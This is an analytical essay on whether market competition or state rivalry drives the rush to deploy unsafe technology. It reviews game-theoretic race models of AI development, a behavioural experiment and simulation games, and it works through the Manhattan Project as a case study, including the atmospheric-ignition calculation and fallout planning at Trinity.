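# What drives the rush to deploy unsafe technology: market competition or state rivalry

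## What is being asked, and what evidence could answer it

Companies and governments sometimes put a technology to use before they have made it safe, because they fear that a rival will get there first. For example, a company releases a product because a competitor has released one, or a government tests a weapon because an enemy may be about to test its own. Either way, they cut short safety work they would otherwise have done, and people outside the contest bear part of the risk.

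The options for slowing the rush to deploy unsafe technology depend on whether market competition or state rivalry does more to drive it. Liability laws and mandatory approval before sale can constrain the companies of one country, but they don't bind foreign governments. That requires an agreement between states.

Expert surveys do not settle the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 AI experts judged 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They rated "competitive dynamics" among the most severe, with a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) if companies and governments continue as they are. But the survey's definition covers both AI developers and "state-like actors", so we cannot tell from this figure which of them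 the experts had in mind. The estimate also comes only from panel members who claimed expertise in that risk, and Saeri and colleagues concede that such people may worry more than most. One of these experts thought that companies could fairly easily slow the race among themselves, for instance through a jointly owned insurance company that polices its members, but was less certain about the international level.

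### Pressure, causes and brakes

Deployment, as distinct from development, means putting a technology to real use, as when an airliner carries passengers or a reactor feeds the grid. For AI, it includes use inside the company that built the system, where a model can do damage before any customer sees it. A full-scale weapon test is a borderline case because it is formally part of development, but it makes sense to count it as deployment since it exposes people to fallout.

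Race-to-deploy pressure is the incentive to deploy a technology earlier, and with less safety work, than one would if no rival existed. It can come from market competition, meaning rivalry between companies for customers, revenue, investment and staff, and from state rivalry, meaning rivalry between governments for security, power or prestige. Nobody can observe the same programme both with and without a rival, so every claim about what caused the hurry is partly a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

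Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has defined "competitive pressure" more precisely as the rate at which a competitor's chance of winning rises as it invests more in winning, with its rival's investment held fixed. If p(x, y) is the chance of winning when one side invests x and the rival invests y, the pressure on that side is ∂p/∂x.

An example helps. Suppose that p = 1/(1 + e^−(x − y)), an S-shaped curve on which equal investments give each side an even chance. Its slope works out as p(1 − p). In a dead heat that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. For a front-runner with a 99 per cent chance of winning it is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so a little extra effort buys roughly one twenty-fifth as much as it would in the dead heat. The front-runner can afford to spend its time on safety. The slope is just as flat for a straggler with a 1 per cent chance, who may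 as well drop out, and if the contest is a pure lottery the slope is flat everywhere. (The slope is only part of the incentive, since a competitor also cares how much winning is worth. With a big enough prize even a comfortable leader may hurry.)

Competition does not always make things less safe. Makers of cars and baby products advertise safety because some customers will pay for it, though when Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2 percent of its buyers took them. Dafoe's point concerns safety measures that do not help a competitor win, because those are the ones it is tempted to drop. One objection is that the real problem is harm to third parties, and that competitors who bore all the risk themselves would take proper care. Dafoe grants that harm to outsiders makes the race much worse, but he thinks the race would happen without it, since a person can rationally accept more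 danger to himself in order to keep up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, similarly cautions that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome, so anyone who blames competition has to show its effect in the particular setting.

A rushed decision has an immediate cause and a set of conditions that allowed it, and the two are easy to confuse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts the case of the Ford Pinto. Imported cars took a growing share of American sales through the 1960s, and Ford responded with a plan to design and build a new model in 25 months. The car reached customers ahead of schedule, with its fuel tank near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision from behind. Foreign competition was the immediate cause of the hurry,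 but Ford was able to sell the car because no check before sale stopped it. A jury found Ford liable only after people had died.

A brake is anything that can stop or delay a deployment, such as approval before release, liability, an independent regulator or an agreement between rivals. The pressure to deploy and the absence of a brake can have different causes. A company may hurry because of a competitor, while its government may have left out a brake because of its rivalry with another government. Analysts would call this a market failure if they considered only the pressure on the company, or geopolitics if they considered only the missing brake.

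People also hurry for reasons unrelated to rivals, and an investigator has to rule these out. Some deadlines, such as a launch window or an election, are fixed, and budgets run out. Hendrycks and colleagues list the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, among the disasters to which competition contributed. But the plant they describe was already running, and its operator neglected maintenance and training as profits fell. Competitors may well have caused the fall in profits, but nobody at Bhopal was racing to deploy a technology first.

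Personal prestige is harder to separate out, because a minister who has publicly promised a date will usually say that the nation needs to meet it. War is harder still. A government at war may rush a weapon into use even if its enemy neither has nor is developing a comparable one, because soldiers are dying every week that it waits. An epidemic can create the same urgency.

### Where the pressure might come from

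The 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues distinguishes a military race from a corporate one. Fear of defeat drives the military race. They imagine leaders who believe that a new weapon carries a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, and that doing without it carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. If those are the only two options, the gamble looks worthwhile to any leader who counts defeat as more than about a tenth as bad as extinction (0.10 divided by 0.99). In the corporate race, companies try to be first to market, and careful ones lose ground to careless ones. The worst that can happen to a company is bankruptcy, which caps what its owners can lose from a disaster, while the harm to everyone else has no such cap. Hendrycks and colleagues want new institutions for coordination in both cases, so their argument does not depend on which race is stronger. Other writers do take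 a side, or can at least be used to represent one.

The case that market competition drives the rush begins with how companies respond to their rivals. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, developers respond to a rival's breakthrough with quick releases of their own, often cutting short planned safety evaluations. A model of competing AI firms by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn appears to support this, judging by the headline of a UChicago News article about it, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

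Others see state rivalry as the deeper source, because a government that fears for its survival will run risks that few shareholders would accept, and it can exempt its own programmes from its rules. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states rather than firms, and work out when a state will deploy a technology before it has learned to reduce the dangers. The result depends largely on enmity, meaning how much each side minds the other's success. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that countries striving to be first to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) risk a race to the bottom in both safety practice and regulation.

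Another possible view is that there are two races and each intensifies the other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats pressure between AI laboratories and pressure between countries as joint causes of more capable and more dangerous systems. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues thought that competitive pressure might worsen geopolitical tension, or the other way round. On this view, the search for a single source is misguided, though it still makes sense to ask which race determined the timing of a particular decision.

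Perhaps the type of competitor hardly matters, and any contest with a large enough prize will drive a rush to deploy unsafe technology. Dafoe's slope does not depend on whether the rival is a company or a state. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, starts from the same premise and applies it to firms, laboratories and states.

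The last, sceptical position is that the state race, at least the one between the United States and China over AI, is largely a story told by interested parties. Rendall and colleagues fear such a race, but even they call it a narrative and judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### Four tests

These positions lead one to expect different things of the historical record, and four tests can tell at least some of them apart.

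The first and easiest test is to check whose move came just before the rushed decision. If a company shortens its safety checks in the week after a competitor's launch, and little has happened between governments for months, the competitor is the likelier cause. But the test is biased towards markets, because companies mostly react to launches, which have known dates. Governments often act on fear of what an enemy may be doing in secret, which leaves no dated event to match to the decision. In a crowded field, some rival will also always have done something in the previous month, so the sequence proves little unless people inside the programme recorded at the time what they were reacting to.

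The removal test, which asks whether the hurry ended when a rival fell away, is stronger when it can be used at all. An enemy's surrender or a competitor's cancelled project is about as close as history comes to a world without the rival. If the hurry stops at that point, that is good evidence that the rival was behind it. If it continues, that is weaker evidence against the rival's role than it looks, because staff, contracts and a promised date can keep a programme moving long after the original reason has gone. A new rival may also have replaced the old one, or the people in charge may not yet know that the old one has dropped out.

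The comparison test is to check whether programmes with only one kind of rival also rush. A secret state project with no commercial competitor shows the effect of state rivalry alone, and a consumer product that no government takes an interest in shows the effect of market competition alone. If both rush, then neither kind of rivalry is necessary, which supports the view that any large prize is enough to cause a rush. But such programmes differ in much besides their rivals, including the technology and usually the decade and the law. And even if each kind of rivalry can cause hurry by itself, the test doesn't show how much each contributed in a programme that faced both.

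The brakes test is for identifying which kind of rivalry weakened the checks on deployment, rather than which kind pushed for it. The evidence includes decisions to waive an approval, cut an inspector's budget or refuse an agreement, and the reasons given for them. Those reasons may not be the real ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American politicians invoke a race with China as an argument against regulating AI, and a company that wants fewer rules for purely commercial reasons can easily borrow that argument. Some checks were also weak long before any race began, in which case the rivals took advantage of a gap they had not made.

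A more serious limit on all four tests is that the cases are few and were not chosen at random. The atomic bomb, the Moon landings and the Space Shuttle, nuclear power stations, a handful of airliners, the COVID-19 vaccines and AI are obvious candidates because something went wrong or because people at the time already spoke of a race. A programme that had rivals but took its time leaves no official inquiry and probably few books. Cases like these can therefore show that a kind of rivalry can produce dangerous haste, and how, but not how often it does.

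Some programmes had a company for a rival, some had a state, and some had both, so there are only a few examples of each. There are almost no programmes without a rival, which would show how much people hurry anyway. With so few cases, a clear counter-example is more useful than several cases that fit. One well-documented programme that rushed without a state rival would refute the claim that only state rivalry causes the problem, which ten consistent cases could not prove.

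## What models and measurements of races show

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races for dangerous technologies, some with companies in mind and others with states. These models can show which features of a rival affect haste, but not who caused the haste in a particular programme. If companies' rivals and governments' rivals differ in those features, we should expect market competition and state rivalry to cause different amounts of haste.

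### How much safety a leader can afford

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race to build the first true AI, but they think the model also applies to other technology races in which arriving first is a large advantage. Later writers have both built on the model and disputed it. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

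A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has to go below s − Δ to win, because it must give up enough safety to make up for its lower capability. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's technology is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's safe success. So the follower will undercut the leader whenever

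s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The highest level of safety the leader can maintain is therefore its lead divided by the enmity. If the lead is larger than the enmity, this ratio is above 1, and the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and suggest that real teams might arrive at this point by repeatedly making small cuts to their precautions in response to each other.

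Here is what the formula gives for a lead of 0.2:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it lets the leader win | Follower's payoff if it undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The follower's two payoffs are equal in every row, so it gains nothing by undercutting. The technology and the lead also stay the same, and changing only the enmity takes the chance of disaster from 80 per cent to zero.

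Armstrong and colleagues also modelled races in which each team knows only its own capability, and races in which no team knows even that. To their surprise, the race is safest when no team knows any capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the model gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, and about 67 per cent if each knows only its own or both teams' capabilities.

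Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With five teams instead of two, it rises to 80 per cent when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, and to about 83 per cent when every team knows them all. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only the weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

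The result about information may not apply to real races. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, point out that in the original model the competitor with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. They added luck, so that a small lead only improves the odds, and found that it was then often safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less hard, and this can outweigh the harm done when others learn that they are close.

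Companies launch products in public, while governments often hide their weapons programmes. This secrecy might make a state programme safer or more dangerous, depending on how much a small lead affects the outcome.

Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's technology is dangerous. The race becomes riskier if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, because losers tend to be the competitors who were behind and skimped on safety, and because each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

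### A race between two states

The teams in these models choose once, but in the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state can wait until it understands the technology better. Each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It also decides each period whether to deploy, and if so, whether to use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

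The danger in this model depends on how much each state knows relative to the other, how much safety it must give up to gain performance, and the enmity between them. More enmity never makes the race safer, but changes in the other two factors can raise or lower the danger.

A state that is behind will gamble on deploying early if it dreads losing and the crude version it can already build has a decent chance of working. Catching up reduces the danger in this case, because the state can then get the same performance from a technology it understands better. If the state does not much mind losing, or if its crude version has little hope of working, it waits, and the danger rises only once it draws level. Stafford and colleagues give the example of the United States developing a new weapon. Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up, while Russia might.

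A large lead may not always make a race safer. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who knows the follower's capability takes just enough risk to stay in front, so the follower never wins and a bigger lead can only improve safety. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the follower has a real chance of winning from behind, which makes a desperate follower dangerous. The leader can also have a reason to hurry if it expects the follower to cause a disaster, because winning first would end the race.

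Making a technology safer can also make a race more dangerous. In one worked example, with enmity at 0.3, both states hold back their most powerful version if each use carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster. Below about 17 per cent, they use it at every stage. Safety research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using a version they had held back. Once the risk is below 17 per cent, reducing it further does make a disaster less likely.

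Stafford and colleagues tried a version of their model in which an accident harms only the state that deployed the technology, and their main results still held. They mention the American military's rapid change from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. This supports Dafoe's claim that a race can happen even when competitors bear the risk themselves.

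### A race between firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI leads to an existential catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

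A simplified calculation shows why adding firms would strengthen the incentive to put speed ahead of safety. Suppose that each of n firms has a 1/n chance of winning. Safety spending benefits a firm only if that firm wins, so its value is proportional to 1/n. In a standard model of contests, a little extra speed raises a firm's chance of winning in proportion to (n − 1)/n². Dividing the second quantity by the first gives (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. The incentive for speed relative to safety is therefore nearly twice as strong with ten firms as with two.

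Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, and that firms race even then. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a firm values safe success at 10 and a catastrophe at −20. With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, getting to AGI first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If more competitors enter and the chance rises to 40 per cent, getting there first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and the firm would prefer that nobody got there. But if a rival gets there first with the same chance of catastrophe, the firm expects 0.4 × −20 = −8, so it would still rather get there first itself.

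Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

In the same example, one firm's slowdown can slow the others. Suppose a rival convincingly shifts its resources to safety and cuts its own chance of causing a catastrophe from 40 to 10 per cent. Losing to that rival now means an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 instead of 8, which is no worse than winning by being reckless, so the firm has much less reason to hurry. This works only if the commitment is credible, because a rival that promised to slow down and then didn't would gain from everyone else's caution.

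Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the same critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make a race with few firms safer, because the firms can then put resources into safety as well as speed. A cap on computing power could therefore raise the risk of catastrophe in an industry with few firms.

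### Whether more rivals are worse

The third of these economists had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about numbers. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes each of them less reckless. The extra chance of winning that a competitor gets from taking more risk is again proportional to (n − 1)/n², which falls from 0.25 with two competitors to 0.09 with ten. The difference lies in who can cause the catastrophe. In Polborn's model the most reckless competitor sets the danger for everybody, whether it wins or loses, so the harm from an extra risk does not shrink as the field grows, while the benefit does. (This needs the competitors to value winning less than they fear the catastrophe. If the prize is large enough, adding a third competitor makes things worse here too.)

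So the effect of the number of competitors depends on the technology. A crowded market is more dangerous than two rival states if only the winner's version can do great harm, but the two states may be more dangerous if any competitor's version can.

Another of Polborn's results applies to races that include both companies and states. All the competitors end up equally reckless, even if some care much more about winning than others, because anyone more careful than the rest gives up a chance of winning without making the world any safer. How safe they can all be depends only on the competitor that most wants to win. An eager government could therefore make companies less careful than they would otherwise have been, and an eager company could do the same to a government. The timing test would be hard to apply to such a race, since most competitors would be reacting to one another and only indirectly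 to the most eager one.

Competition can also delay deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. The firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market, but its release also shows whether the technology is safe. Because the two firms' systems are similar, a firm that waits can learn from its rival's accident. If private testing works well and the advantage of going first is large, both firms may release too early. If private testing is poor, each may wait in the hope that the other will release first, even when they would earn more together if both released immediately.

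Choi and colleagues find that early release becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. If one firm's system is safe, a similar system is probably safe too, so a firm that waits is likely to face a successful rival that already has the customers. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe, which is true of most software but not of a weapon that starts a war.

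### What people do when they race

Models assume that competitors calculate their best choice, while *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports what 338 people recruited online did when told to act as companies developing a technology. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

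The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent made unsafe choices about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and participants' general taste for gambling did not predict their behaviour.

The opponent's last move did predict whether participants chose the unsafe option. If a participant had just played safe and the race was level, the odds that they would switch to the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. People who were behind also tended to choose it more, but despite the paper's title, the evidence for this is weak. The effect is barely statistically significant in the full analysis (p = 0.048) and is not significant when the researchers leave out what the participant did in the first round (p = 0.113). They found both patterns by exploring the data after their predictions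 had failed, so another experiment should check them.

The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition, and no participant played a government. It does give some support to the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe, because participants responded to reckless rivals by acting recklessly themselves.

Simulation games include governments, but their data are less reliable. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants act as American and Chinese leaders and as technology companies. The companies generally raced each other, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. They then tended to side with their own governments, forming an American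 bloc and a Chinese bloc. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Players usually managed to cooperate only when a government nationalised companies or formed partnerships with them, and even then deception was common.

These findings come from an independent interviewer's structured interviews with three facilitators, who described the games from memory. The designers built the game around a race, so races were to be expected. It is more interesting that rivalry between companies so often turned into rivalry between states, which fits the view that the two races intensify each other.

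People may also rush for credit alone. In a study of protein-structure research in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (2025), Hill and Stein found that competition for the recognition that goes to whoever publishes first lowered the quality of the work. These scientists were not competing for a product market or against an enemy state, so this is some evidence that any attractive enough prize will make people rush. However, a low-quality scientific result is a much milder problem than danger to the public.

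### How companies and states differ

Like Dafoe's slope, these models apply to both companies and states, because they use the same quantities for both, such as the lead, the value of the prize and the enmity between competitors. If market competition and state rivalry have different effects, it should be because those quantities differ or because someone can enforce rules on one kind of competitor and not on the other.

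In these models, enmity is how much worse a competitor finds its rival's success than its own, divided by how much worse it finds a disaster than its own success. A competitor can have high enmity because it hates losing or because it would suffer little from a disaster. Enmity is therefore not necessarily lower between firms than between states, even though companies rarely want to destroy each other and the staff of a failed company can work for the winner.

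To use invented numbers again, suppose a firm values its own success at 100 and a rival's success, which would bankrupt it, at 0. Suppose also that a disaster would harm outsiders but do nothing worse to the firm than bankrupt it. The firm's enmity is then (100 − 0)/(100 − 0) = 1, the maximum, even though it bears its rival no ill will. With a lead of 0.2, its safety level can be only 0.2. If the disaster would instead kill everyone, including the firm's owners, and they value that at −900, enmity falls to 100/1,000 = 0.1, and the firm can be completely safe with the same lead.

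A government facing that second kind of disaster might value its rival's success at −400, because it expects the rival would then conquer it. Its enmity is 500/1,000 = 0.5, and it can maintain a safety level of 0.4.

So the assumption seems reasonable for dangers that would also kill the people who run the company, if they believe in those dangers. It is much less reliable for a defective car or airliner, which mostly harms customers and bystanders. Choi and colleagues likewise assume that a firm pays for only part of the damage it does. Liability law can lower enmity in this sense by making a disaster more expensive for the company, up to the point of bankruptcy.

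The experiment with 338 participants shows how payoffs can create high enmity between strangers. A loser missed the prize of 100 units and kept perhaps 5 to 20 units from the individual rounds, while a winner who suffered a setback kept nothing. By the same formula, the participants' enmity was around 0.9. The example of Britain and Russia suggests that enmity also varies a great deal between states. None of these models includes a measurement of enmity in real companies or governments, so anyone who uses enmity to explain a particular case has to find out what the people in charge thought they would lose.

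Enforcement is a clearer difference. Suppose a law requires every competitor to choose a safety level of at least 0.8. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then be completely safe at any level of enmity, even though the law doesn't require complete safety, because the follower would have to go below 0.8 to overtake it. This may be one reason AI firms call for common rules. Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms can favour such rules out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

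A government can impose a minimum like this on companies within its borders, but two great powers would need a treaty to set one. Each would then have to judge whether the other was complying and decide for itself how to respond to cheating. Emery and colleagues note that proposals to calm a race through taxes or government purchasing assume the technology will be developed inside one country.

That advantage disappears when companies compete across borders, because a national law then binds only some of them. A government may also choose not to use its power. Choi and colleagues observe that several competition authorities have studied the market for AI models without examining how competition affects safety. They suggest that international rivalry may have led governments to care more about helping new companies enter the race.

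## The Manhattan Project

The American government built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, which some people now propose as a model for AI. The project had no commercial competitors, so any rival that caused its haste must have been a state.

The project began with the fear of a German bomb. Scientists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938, and many people believed that Germany might be up to two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In August 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Franklin Roosevelt a letter urging work on a bomb. *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007) notes that Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, actually wrote the letter.

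The fear peaked in the summer of 1942, when the Americans moved from research to production. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium, wrote in June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about German work, so he assumed that German scientists were as good as his own and might have started earlier. This assumption also helped him argue for more resources.

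At about the same time, German officials decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and kept only a modest research programme on reactors. The Americans were therefore racing a rival that had never seriously tried to build a bomb. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, competitors are safest when none of them knows anyone's capabilities. Here, however, the Americans hurried because they did not know Germany's capabilities and assumed the worst.

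American taxpayers paid about $2 billion for the project, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. General Leslie Groves ran the project, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, supervised him. Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945, approved the use of the bomb, mostly by letting existing plans go ahead. Roosevelt, and then Truman, could have stopped the project at any time. Britain could at least have objected to the bomb's use, because it had agreed with the United States in 1943 that neither would use the bomb without the other's consent. The scientists could argue or resign. Secrecy kept everyone else, including the courts and the press, from intervening.

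### After Germany dropped out

The removal test is hard to date here because the Americans learned only gradually that they had no German competitor. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was making no real progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not rely on this while reports suggested that Germany had enough raw material. In February Stimson told congressional leaders that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

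Better evidence came from Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. HistoryNet recounts that in November 1944 they found a large collection of German scientists' papers at Strasbourg, including correspondence with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves still waited for confirmation, which came with Germany's collapse the following spring.

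Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project to deter Germany from using a bomb of its own. By 1944 he doubted that his work was justified, but he says in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* that he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. When he learned that they had given up, he asked to leave Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. He was the only scientist there to resign for this reason, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

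In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, Rotblat explains why others stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some colleagues thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed that these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. This is one man's memory after forty years, and he had his own decision to defend, but it suggests that a rival can be the reason a project starts without being the reason its staff stay.

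The work sped up after Goudsmit's finding. In *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Los Alamos historian Alan Carr describes how 200 construction workers at the test site worked 30 days without a day off in the spring of 1945, took a short break, and then did the same twice more. A technical setback partly explains the pace. In July 1944 the laboratory had found that its simpler design would not work with plutonium, so it had to develop a harder one, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. It was still catching up when plutonium began to arrive in larger amounts.

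The war with Japan also gave the Americans a reason to hurry. Japan was not about to build a bomb, so this urgency came from the war itself and would have existed without any race. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American military research, told Roosevelt in 1943 that the project's emphasis would shift if the target were Japan instead of Germany.

The Soviet Union was an ally, but some of the people in charge already saw it as the next rival. Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Groves told a government hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge. Truman was due to negotiate with Joseph Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945, and Carr writes that Groves ordered the test for 16 July so that Truman would know whether he had a working bomb.

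The money already spent added to the pressure. James Byrnes, who directed the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that spending was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring relentless investigation.

So fear of Germany cannot explain the haste of 1945. State rivalry still could, because the Soviet Union had partly taken Germany's place and the Potsdam deadline came from relations between governments. The war with Japan might well have been enough to keep the project hurrying, but nobody can check this because the war lasted until after the bombs fell.

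### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the air. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, quickly dismissed the idea. Compton took it more seriously. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him after the war, reported that he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the opposite choice, in which a leader risks human extinction to avoid defeat.

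Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can fuse if they are hot enough. The energy released could heat the surrounding air and make more nuclei fuse. But very hot air also loses energy as radiation, and the reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller therefore calculated the ratio of losses to gains at different temperatures. They deliberately overstated the danger by assuming that nuclei react whenever they collide and that the energy stays where it is released.

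Even then, the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. The gap was narrowest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. By their figures, heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, while the device tested in 1945 held about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Even if someone built a bomb that large, a further loss of energy, from hot electrons to light, would stop the reaction.

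According to Carr, Bethe and Konopinski had worked out the answer before the test, but the three-author report dates from 1946. The report still called for more research because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data.

The claim that the scientists accepted a "three in a million" chance of destroying the world comes from Buck's article. She wrote that this was the highest risk Compton would accept and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes how a writer named Dudley repeated the figure more than a decade later and Bethe answered that ignition was "simply impossible". The surviving calculation supports Bethe to the extent that it compares two rates of energy flow and does not produce a probability.

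The scientists made this check when they feared Germany most, and there is no sign that they cut it short. The disaster would have killed them too, and the models in the previous section predict the least recklessness in that situation. But only people inside the project could check the reasoning, and Teller, one of the three people who wrote the report, was keen to build much larger bombs.

### Fallout at Trinity

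Fallout mostly threatened people outside the project. The Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, took place in the New Mexico desert. According to the National Park Service, some ranchers lived 13 miles away and tens of thousands of people lived within 50 miles. Nobody told them about the test until after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned before the test that radioactive dust might fall on nearby towns and force an evacuation. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Groves worried that an evacuation would attract reporters. When James Nolan, a doctor at Los Alamos, brought him a plan for monitoring and evacuation, Groves asked whether Nolan was a propagandist for Hearst, the newspaper owner. Groves approved the plan only after the project's chief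 medical officer, Stafford Warren, intervened.

Fear of lawsuits helped the case for precautions. OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, an official history from the American energy department, says that Groves feared legal blame if things went wrong, and that army agents mapped everyone living within 40 miles. In May, the project exploded about 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material to see how the material would spread. On the day of the Trinity test, more than 140 soldiers stood ready to evacuate and house up to 450 people.

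The threshold for evacuation was high. Nolan's plan had assumed that nobody should receive more than 5 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) at once, which was already 50 times the daily limit of 0.1. Six days before the test, Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, approved evacuating people only if they were likely to receive a total of 60 to 100 roentgens.

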